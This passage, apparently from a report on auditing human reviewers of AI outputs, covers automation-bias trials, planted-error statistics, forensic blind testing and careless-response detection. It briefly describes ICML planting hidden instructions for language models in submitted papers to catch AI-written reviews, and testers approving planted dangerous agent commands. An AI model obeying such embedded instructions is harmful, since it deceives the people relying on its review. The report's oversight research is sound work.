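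These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of the faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the whole 14.4-point difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, where the difference must have been twice as large. The physicians would then have correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, or about 54% using the researchers' adjusted difference of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was presumably larger.

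According to the registration, a larger difference in scores between the groups would indicate stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that a missed error need not mean automation bias, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A confident but mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may mislead a doctor in the same way. Both groups in the trial knew that their recommendations came from ChatGPT, and they differed only in whether some of the recommendations were wrong. To show that the AI source mattered, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

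*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which a colleague or an AI had supposedly given. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were right. For about half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested one was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested one was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

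When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

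These results support most of the objection, but not all of it. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still ended well short of the fair mark, and the AI label widened that gap by a much smaller amount. It did so only for harsh marks, so the teachers were not deferring to AI in general. But wrong information alone cannot explain the label's effect, since the information was identical. The results don't show how much of the 1.39 points came from the suggested mark, because every teacher saw one. Some may have thought the exercise deserved less than 8.

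Even if the objection is right about Qazi's trial, it does not make human review any safer. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much if the doctor would have believed a colleague as readily. But the objection affects the choice of remedy. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI might help if they trust machines too much, but if they trust any well-written argument, it would leave them just as exposed to a mistaken colleague.

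Rubber-stamping is a different failure from automation bias. A doctor can study the patient's symptoms, weigh ChatGPT's argument against them, and still be misled because the argument is plausible. Rubber-stamping doesn't require a machine, since a doctor can approve a colleague's work unread. So a missed planted error doesn't show whether the reviewer inspected the item or would have been more careful with a person's work. To establish rubber-stamping, an auditor needs to plant errors that nearly anyone who looked would notice, like the wrong digits in Beck's tables. Faulty medical reasoning is a poor choice because careful readers may find it convincing.

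Warnings about individual recommendations can help people avoid such mistakes. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings may have prompted them to inspect doubtful cases more closely, but they could have gained the same points by trusting the ratings without inspecting the cases. The researchers could test which explanation is right by making some of the ratings wrong.

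### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table compares the results that can be expressed as a catch rate. The figure for Qazi's trial is the estimate above. The figure for Pesapane's experiment is the share of altered recommendations that readers did not follow when they saw the advice first.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Share of items with a planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
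| Anthropic | An agent's commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested mammogram categories | 12 in 50 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Beck and colleagues | Extracted figures that broke a rule | 4 in 7 for all error types | 31% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Suggested diagnoses | 3 in 6 | about 54% to 62% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Suggested mammogram categories | 3 in 10 | 64% |
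| Beck and colleagues | Extracted figures with a copying mistake | 4 in 7 for all error types | 82% |

People may be far worse at reviewing commands than figures or diagnoses, but the experiments also differ in other ways that affect the catch rate. Planted errors were common in all of them except Anthropic's, where a tester who answered 50 prompts would have met one dangerous command, a prevalence of 2%. Research on baggage screening suggests that this low prevalence alone would reduce the catch rate.

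The testers were also the only people in the table who had other work to do. Beck's workers only had to check the figures, and the radiologists and physicians were there to make diagnoses. A permission prompt interrupts a developer's work, and approving it is the quickest way to resume. The prompt may also leave out information the developer needs, as it did in some of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Beck's workers, by contrast, had the table and the rules on the same screen as the figure.

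What counts as catching an error also differs between these experiments. A tester only had to refuse a command, without explaining what was wrong with it, whereas a physician had to doubt the wrong diagnosis and find the right one. A physician who distrusted ChatGPT but could not solve the case would therefore count as having missed the error.

In Beck's study, reviewers doing the same task on the same screen caught 82% of copying mistakes but only 31% of broken rules. Planting only one of these kinds of error would have made human review look much more or much less effective. The average across the study's four kinds of error is about 67%, but it would fall if the AI began to make fewer copying mistakes and just as many of the others. A catch rate therefore applies to the mix of errors, the prevalence and the job for which it was measured.

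A result from one kind of review may not apply to the rest of the same person's job. A developer who works with a coding agent reviews both the code it writes and the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Little is known about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully are also careful with its permission prompts.

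## How many planted errors an audit needs and what the result means

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but their usual rate could be well above or below that. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 56% to 94%. The same score could therefore come from someone who usually misses about 44% of errors or from someone who misses about 6%.

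If the reviewer catches 160 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. Planting ten times as many errors makes the interval only about three times narrower, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

Small samples also make it hard to rank reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors in the long run, and an auditor plants 20 errors for each. Their scores will differ by at least four in over a fifth of such audits, so scores of 16 and 12 are poor evidence that one reviewer is better.

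### When a reviewer misses nothing

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still have a miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A reviewer who misses one error in five, for example, has about an 11% chance of catching all ten planted errors.

To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we can set that chance to 5%:

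(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Likewise, if a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors in an audit, the result supports the claim that the reviewer misses fewer than 10% of them. Catching all 300 would support a claim of fewer than 1%.

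One miss in 30 planted errors raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 10% to about 15%, and the auditor would need to plant 46 errors, with only one missed, to bring it back below 10%. The auditor should choose the number of errors in advance, because one who keeps planting errors until the score looks good will report a miss rate that is too low.

These calculations assume that the results are independent. If an auditor shows the same wrong invoice to 300 people, the result is precise for that invoice but reveals little about other errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) tested AI reviewers on manuscripts with planted errors and grouped the results into 145 clusters, one for each error, to account for this dependence.

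### One error for each person

Suppose an auditor plants one error for each of 100 reviewers, and 80 catch it. The group's catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%. But each reviewer scores either 0% or 100%, and neither is a sensible estimate of how well that person checks.

As in Anthropic's experiment, one error each also can't show how much the reviewers differ. A second error of equal difficulty would begin to distinguish a group in which everyone catches 80% of errors from one in which 80 people catch all of them and 20 catch none:

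| Expected number of reviewers | Everyone catches 80% | 80 catch everything, 20 catch nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a single planted error | 80 | 80 |
| Catch both of two | 64 | 80 |
| Catch one of two | 32 | 0 |
| Catch neither | 4 | 20 |

Two errors per person are enough to detect large differences within the group, but not to identify the careless reviewers. In the second column, four of the 100 people miss both errors by chance. Auditors need dozens of errors per person to judge individuals, and the airport scores became moderately reliable only after about 100.

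### Counting rejections of sound work

A reviewer can achieve any catch rate by rejecting enough items at random. Someone who rejects 80% of the queue unread will catch about 80% of the planted errors but also reject about 80% of the sound work. To detect this, the auditor has to measure the false-rejection rate too.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

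d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who rejects at random rejects faulty and sound items at the same rate, so d′ is zero whatever that rate is.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ |
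|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and rejects readily | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Checks and rejects reluctantly | 60% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Rejects 80% at random | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Rejects 2% at random | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The first two reviewers are about equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones. They differ in how sure they need to be before they reject an item, and a manager could change that with clearer instructions. For Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, d′ would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts and almost zero if they refused 13%.

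The formula can't be used when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half an item to the count and one to the total, so that 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31, or 98%. An auditor should report both rates alongside d′, because an organisation may care much more about one kind of mistake than the other.

In a live queue, a rejection that looks false may be correct because the output contains a real error. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that airports record alarms caused by real weapons separately and count them as hits. An audit could do the same for AI outputs if a second reviewer checked each rejected output that the auditor had not planted.

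### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software testers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program still contains. In this method, called error seeding, someone adds known bugs to the code and testers then look for bugs without knowing which are which. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs, they have found 75%. If they also find nine real ones, and those are also 75% of the total, there must have been

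9 / 0.75 = 12 real bugs,

of which three remain. The same arithmetic works for a batch of AI outputs.

The estimate holds only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the testers find 75% of planted bugs but only half of the real ones, there were 18 real bugs and nine remain. Chance adds more uncertainty. The confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from 51% to 91%, which alone would put the total number of real bugs between about 10 and 18.

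An audit can badly underestimate the number of real errors if it assumes that reviewers find them as often as planted ones. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites two relevant studies of medical papers. In one, peer reviewers found about a third of the major errors planted in trial reports. In the other, 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a trial report. At that rate, a reader would find about two discrepancies, and someone who assumed this was a third of the total would estimate that the report contained six. The readers and tasks differed, so the comparison is only an illustration, but planted errors may well be more conspicuous than unintended ones.

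### What planting does to the queue

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people find a larger share of errors when they are more common. In a queue of 200 items with two real errors, the error rate is 1%. Adding four items with planted errors raises it to 6 out of 204, or about 3%, and two thirds of the errors in the queue are then planted.

The auditor could restore the original prevalence by also adding sound items, but four planted errors a day would need 396 of them, tripling the work of a reviewer who handles 200 items a day. Planting errors slowly is usually more practical. At four a day, the audit reaches 30 planted errors in eight working days and 300 in 75. One a day keeps prevalence at about 1.5%, but takes 30 working days to support a claim of "below 10%" and well over a year to support "below 1%".

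A team can reach those totals much sooner than one person. Ten reviewers who each receive one planted error a day will see 300 in 30 working days, but only 30 each. The result then measures the team's combined performance on that mix of errors.

### Nine errors in one manuscript

Auditors must also decide what counts as catching an error. The BMJ, a British medical journal, faced this problem when it tested its peer reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) disguised three published clinical trial reports and added nine major and five minor errors to each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part.

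*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Some reviewers then had a day of training or received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, those who got neither found an average of 2.13 major errors, or 24%, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. Their catch rate was 76% for an editor who only wants to keep a bad paper out of the journal, but 24% for one who wants a full list of what to fix.

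Reporting few errors also doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer read carelessly. In an earlier BMJ experiment, described by HowStuffWorks, editors planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two, and none found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of the reviewers. She had listed three fatal flaws, judged the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one.

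Planting a single error in each item avoids this problem, because the reviewer can't stop after finding a different planted one. The auditor should also ask why the reviewer rejected the item, since the reason may not be the planted error. In the BMJ trial, the error that reviewers detected most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Only a little over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers mentioned it.

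The BMJ trial had no sound versions of the papers, so it can't show how often the same reviewers would have rejected good work. Trained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper more often (92% after the self-teaching package and 84% after the training day). They might only have become harsher, but they also identified about three of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, which suggests the training improved their checking a little.

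Peer reviewers may also hand the checking to an AI, and the catch rate then partly measures the AI. To detect this, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) planted hidden instructions for language models in every paper submitted in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI use. A critic quoted by The Transmitter called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems. Hidden prompts can detect some forbidden use of AI, but a reviewer they don't flag may still not have read the paper.

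### Where the errors come from and how hard they are

An organisation's past failures are the best starting point for planted errors because they come from the system under review, in the form reviewers will see. An auditor can collect them from incident reports, complaints and corrected outputs, then remove any details that would identify the old case.

However, a list of past failures contains only the ones somebody noticed. If reviewers routinely overlook missing allergy warnings, few of those omissions will be on the list. Auditors can look for such gaps by having specialists thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved outputs against the source documents.

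Invented errors tend to be too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that ordinary language models quickly reached the maximum score. Making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would have to notice missing information that mattered.

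Planting both easy and hard errors helps to distinguish a failure to inspect from a lack of skill. A reviewer who misses even blatant errors probably isn't looking, while one who catches those but misses subtle ones may need training or more time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems with graded errors and found both patterns. The weakest systems detected fewer than 5% of the blatant errors, and the strongest detected 57% to 73% of the subtle ones.

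The difficulty of a test can greatly change its result. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines the tests firearms examiners take to show they can tell whether a particular gun fired a bullet. These tests are typically easy for a competent examiner, and error rates are usually 1% or less. But in a 2023 test, none of the four bullets in question came from the gun that fired the sample. One bullet was obviously different, and 98% of examiners excluded it. For the other three, about 19% of the answers wrongly declared a match and almost half were "inconclusive".

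Some of the examiners in that test assumed that at least one bullet must match. Reviewers could make a similar guess if every audited batch contained exactly one planted error. The auditor should therefore vary the number of planted errors and include some batches with none.

Someone other than the reviewers should grade the difficulty of the planted errors before the audit begins. In a study of fingerprint examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center, researchers used software to score the quality of 376 prints planted in 144 fake cases. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) reports that examiners reached the correct conclusion for 68% of the good prints but only 31% of the worst.

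Examiners reported no match for 41% of the fingerprints even though the right person was in the database. Most of these misses occurred because the computer search did not return that person as a candidate. When it did, examiners wrongly dismissed the person only twice. An auditor of AI outputs should similarly check that reviewers could see the evidence they needed. Otherwise, the auditor may blame reviewers for a fault in their software.

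### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston laboratory has planted fake cases in its ordinary work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, buys blood with a known alcohol content, and submits the fake cases through the police property room. The division aims for fake cases to equal about 5% of the laboratory's casework.

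Of the 901 fake cases completed by the end of 2018, analysts recognised only 51, or about 6%, often because of small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division began filling them in with the wrong hand. Other cases had consecutive numbers, or fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

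An auditor of AI outputs has to check planted errors for similar clues. A planted error might have an odd timestamp, a different font or a patient number that doesn't exist, or be the only output in the queue without a log of how the AI produced it. The BMJ's disguise failed for reviewers who searched for the papers and found the published originals. Some of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors.

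The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for recognising a fake case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This encourages them to report their suspicions, which helps the quality division make better fakes and count recognised cases separately. The scheme also made analysts more alert to the programme, so an auditor who copied it would risk having reviewers look for signs of a test instead of faults in the work.

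All 901 completed cases were satisfactory. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of unsatisfactory work below about 0.3%, but the total combines very different jobs. Toxicology accounted for 381 cases and digital forensics for only ten. With no failures in ten cases, the true failure rate in digital forensics could still be as high as 26%.

What an audit result means depends just as much on what counts as "satisfactory". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 fake firearms cases. However, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the comparisons that should have matched and 74% of those that should not. The laboratory accepts such answers when the evidence is too poor to decide, and it had deliberately made many of the comparisons difficult.

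Examiners compared items from different guns 143 times and gave a definite answer only 37 times. They made no false matches, so the upper bound on the false-match rate is about 2% if all 143 comparisons count and 8% if only the definite answers do. Both bounds are too low, because many comparisons came from the same case. Scurich and Albright argue that tests should score every answer, including "inconclusive". Reviewers of AI outputs who can send a doubtful item to a colleague need a similar rule, because otherwise they could avoid every miss by referring every item.

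The auditor's answer key can also be wrong. A Houston analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. Before blaming a reviewer for an unexpected answer, an auditor should have an expert recheck the planted item.

### Making sure an approved error does no harm

Every planted error must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. A forensic laboratory in Houston uses an internal database to keep DNA from fake cases out of the national one. It also assigns fake fingerprints only to burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because its examiners search prints from those crimes in the local database alone.

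For AI outputs, software can briefly hold every approved item and compare it with a list of planted ones that reviewers can't see. If the comparison fails, the item should stay blocked. The software must also contain the effects of a rejection, since a reviewer who spots a dangerous prescription may phone the ward. Somebody has to be ready to tell the reviewer, and anyone the reviewer has alerted, that the prescription was a test.

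When an auditor plants an error in a real output, the restored version should go back into the review queue, preferably to a different reviewer. Suppose an auditor changes the dose in a real discharge summary, and the reviewer approves it. The hospital can't just restore the right dose and send the summary out, because nobody has reviewed the restored version.

### Telling reviewers, giving feedback and retiring errors

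Announcing each test in advance would defeat its purpose. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that laboratories may analyse a known test sample several times and report the average, but analyse ordinary samples only once. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples they didn't know were tests.

An organisation can still tell reviewers that it plants errors, without telling them when or where. Reviewers may then check more carefully, but the measurement remains valid for their ordinary work as long as the planting continues. Openness may also reduce resentment. Gardner and Neuman (2023) surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners for *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*. Examiners whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them significantly more favourably than other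 examiners did. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with more willing staff may have been more likely to start testing.

Immediate feedback is best for teaching, but it reveals which items were planted. An auditor who mainly wants a measurement can wait until the end of the audit, then show reviewers what they missed and ask what happened. Their answers may help improve the process. In one Houston case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, so the laboratory added a third check. Feedback probably needs repeating, because the benefit of the BMJ's training was no longer clear six months later.

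Once reviewers have discussed a planted error, the auditor should retire it. Houston's drug analysts recognized some test samples when two people sitting near each other received the same sample and noticed their results were almost identical. To find out whether older errors have become known, the auditor can mix them with new ones of the same difficulty. If reviewers catch 90% of the old errors and 70% of the new ones, 70% is the better estimate of how often they catch errors they have never seen.

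## Studies that measured the same people in several ways

A missed planted error doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. A log or an interview might explain why, if it reflects what the reviewer actually did. Researchers can test whether it does by using several measures on the same people at once. Psychologists in Berlin did this in a series of experiments with an automated system that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft.

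### Readings hidden until someone clicks

AutoCAMS simulated a life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The operator could accept the diagnosis straight away or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log recorded which ones each operator had opened. The researchers had worked out in advance which ones an operator needed to check each diagnosis.

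The operators were engineering students who had trained for several hours. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and gave them two small extra jobs to do at the same time.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed 23 students who each dealt with 14 faults. The aid's diagnoses were all correct except the last. Seventeen students (74%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those seventeen had left some of the evidence unopened, while the rest had opened everything they needed to prove the aid wrong.

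The log of earlier faults was a good indicator of who would accept the wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the error opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, and those who missed it opened 49%. Only six students caught the error, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

Students who checked diagnoses carefully were no more watchful in general. The aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the faults, which students could notice only by looking at the readings when nothing seemed wrong. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis looked at the readings at such times no more than those who missed it. Half the students had experienced missed alarms in training, and only 18% of them overlooked the first one in the experiment, compared with 80% of those who had only received a warning. But both groups accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

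### Opening everything and still accepting the wrong answer

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that opening the evidence was a poor guide to whether people would catch an error. In the first experiment, 42 students used an automated aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to check it.

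Another 14 students worked without the aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly. Most of the students with the aid could presumably have solved it too, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the 18 misses. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands had no such comparison group.

The students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than those who missed it, but did not open significantly more readings. They slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others took about as long per reading as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had worked at the same pace during the earlier, correct diagnoses, so no one could have predicted from those timings who would miss the error.

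Noticing the error may cause the extra time, rather than result from it. A student who sees a flow rate that doesn't fit the diagnosis will naturally stop and look again. An auditor could therefore compare the time a reviewer spends on a planted error with their usual time. A reviewer who slows down but still approves the item may have noticed something and dismissed it. This comparison won't always work. Beck's crowdworkers, for example, spent the same time on a screen whether or not they judged it correctly.

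In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a final wrong diagnosis. They then also asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed, and five had.

Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, so they may have reported what they expected to see. The fifth student knew about all the contradictory readings but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why. In the radiology research's terms, four of these misses look like recognition errors and one like a decision error.

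Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings. The comparison is slightly unfair, because someone who has just found a contradiction has a reason to remember it. The four students who instead accepted the diagnosis might have taken in the numbers and then forgotten them. Still, asking a specific question within moments revealed a difference between people that the log could not show.

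| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | 3 or 4 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 |

Overall, about four in ten of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. If a log shows that a reviewer never opened the necessary evidence, they probably didn't check the output against it, but opening the evidence doesn't mean they checked.

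Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation*, so their paper is not a separate confirmation. They add that each student had first passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, which again makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation.

Students' stated trust in the aid did not closely match how much they checked. Some of those who worked with it longest saw it make a mistake at the start. Their trust dropped and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early mistake. An auditor who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the early mistake no longer affected them.

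Engineering students in a simulation may behave differently from professionals in their own jobs. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices follow wrong advice from automated systems, so experience alone is unlikely to prevent this.

### Survey answers that nobody thought about

Psychologists who run surveys also need to know whether respondents read the questions before ticking the boxes. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show a notable lack of effort. Far more may show it for only part of a survey.

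In 2012, Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig compared several ways of detecting careless answers in the same respondents. They planted check questions, timed the responses, asked people how diligent they had been, and calculated how consistent and how unusual their answers were. They identified about 10% to 12% of the undergraduates who took a long survey for course credit as careless. These students fell into two groups that required different measures to detect. One group answered more or less at random, and the other followed a pattern, such as giving the same answer many times in a row.

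A test of whether people answer similar questions consistently may miss someone who ticks "agree" fifty times in a row, because their answers will match. It will detect someone who answers at random, but a check for long runs of the same answer usually won't. Reviewers of AI outputs can be careless in similar ways. A search for reviewers who approve everything would find Reviewer C, who approved all 1,000 outputs, but not Reviewer B, who rejected 20 at random.

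A check question is the survey version of an obvious planted error. One example is an instruction to choose "strongly disagree", which anyone who reads it can follow. *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024) calls such questions direct measures and compares them, in five experiments, with indirect measures, which researchers calculate afterwards from the answers.

A single check question is a poor test of someone who is inattentive only some of the time. A respondent who leaves a scattered fifth of the survey questions unread will still pass one check question about 80% of the time. Likewise, to detect a reviewer who reads most outputs but skips some, an auditor needs to plant several obvious errors throughout the working day.

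Response time can fail to reveal carelessness even when people are careless on purpose. For a dissertation on personality questionnaires, Kupffer told some participants to answer carelessly, distracted others, and left a control group alone. The participants told to be careless differed significantly from the control group on every measure except the time they took to finish. Perhaps ranking statements at random takes about as long as ranking them carefully.

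The distracted participants did not differ significantly from the control group on most measures. They probably resemble tired or busy reviewers more than people acting careless on request do, so this result suggests that lapses may be hard to detect from behaviour alone. But the distraction may have been too weak to make people careless.

Kupffer also interviewed the participants afterwards. They commonly said that when they felt unsure, tired or listless, they read the statements superficially, thought less about them, chose a random order or copied the order on the screen. Copying that order is much like accepting an AI's suggestion unchanged.

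Researchers need stronger evidence of carelessness for some uses than for others, and Ward and Meade (2023) recommend different levels of screening in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*. An employer who wrongly accuses a reviewer does much more harm than a researcher who loses a little data by wrongly discarding a survey response, so the employer should want several measures to agree first.

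### Mouse and scroll traces

Crowd work lets researchers compare behaviour with accuracy on a larger scale, because thousands of people do short online tasks with known correct answers. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) recorded workers' clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then trained models to predict the quality of the work from these records.

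In one task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. Rzeszotarski and Kittur counted a submission as a pass if at least 80% of the words were right, and 116 of the 185 submissions passed. Their model correctly predicted a pass or fail for 83% of submissions. Some of this success was almost automatic, because the model used the number of boxes a worker had clicked, and a worker who clicks nothing gets about 73% of the words right and fails. When the researchers removed the clicks and left only mouse movement, scrolling and timing, the model was still right 78% of the time.

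In another task, workers wrote keywords for pictures, and two raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be clear cheating. A model that used the worker's time and the number of different characters typed identified cheating with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for labeling every submission honest. The number of different characters is a feature of the finished work, so this was not purely a test of how workers behaved while producing it.

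Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, ran a harder test, in which they evaluated their models on workers who were not in the training data. The study had 106 workers, who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search.

| Task | What the traces had to predict | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
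| Ticking nouns, without click counts | Pass or fail | 78% | 63% |
| Writing keywords | Cheating or not | 93% | 85% |
| Judging web pages | Right or wrong | 69% | 66% |

The best model that used only traces was right 68.8% of the time about whether a worker's judgment was correct, compared with 65.6% for always guessing that it was. A simpler model much like Rzeszotarski and Kittur's was right only 60.4% of the time. But relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so some judgments counted as wrong may have been careful ones that differed from the expert's.

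Testing on new people matters because a model can otherwise learn to recognise individuals. Only 21 workers produced the 185 noun submissions, so the model had often trained on other work by the same person. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur predicted the exact score from traces such as mouse movements, the correlation was 0.33. It rose to 0.89 when they added the worker's identity to the model's inputs.

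Goyal and colleagues found the same with workers whose earlier judgments were known. A worker's record correctly predicted 69.6% of the time whether a new judgment was right, and adding traces of scrolling and mouse movements raised this only to 70.3%. An auditor who already has a reviewer's results on planted errors would probably learn little more from such traces.

Traces predicted scores least well when the work required understanding. In Rzeszotarski and Kittur's third task, workers read a passage and answered nine questions about it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, so the model accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. One of the nine was a check question that workers could answer from the text of another question, without reading the passage. Workers got it right in all but four of the 63 submissions, yet the average score was only 5.3 out of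 nine. Nearly everyone had read the questions, but many misunderstood the passage or did not read it closely enough.

Weak predictions can still be useful when there are many of them. Several workers had judged some of the same web pages, and Goyal and colleagues used the traces to predict which judgments were reliable and gave those more weight. The combined answers were right 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple majority vote. A company could similarly use traces to choose which approvals to recheck, since a wrong prediction would waste only a few minutes, but the predictions would be far too unreliable to support an accusation against one person.

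### Patterns an auditor might find

Combining measures helps most when they could fail for different reasons. For some common combinations of results, the table gives the most likely explanation, an innocent or less obvious alternative, and a way to tell the two apart. "Fast" means too fast to have read the parts that could contain the fault.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Alternative | Test to separate them |
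|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approval, obvious error missed | No inspection | The reviewer saw the error and pressed the wrong key | Let reviewers take back an approval, and plant more obvious errors |
| Slow approval, error missed | Failed recognition or judgment | The item was open while the reviewer did something else | Ask at once what the output and the evidence contained |
| Fast rejection of an error | Expertise | The reviewer rejects items at random, or knows this planted error | Measure rejections of sound items, and plant new errors |
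| Slow rejection of an error | Careful inspection | A colleague or another tool pointed out the error | Ask for the reason, and repeat the test without outside help |
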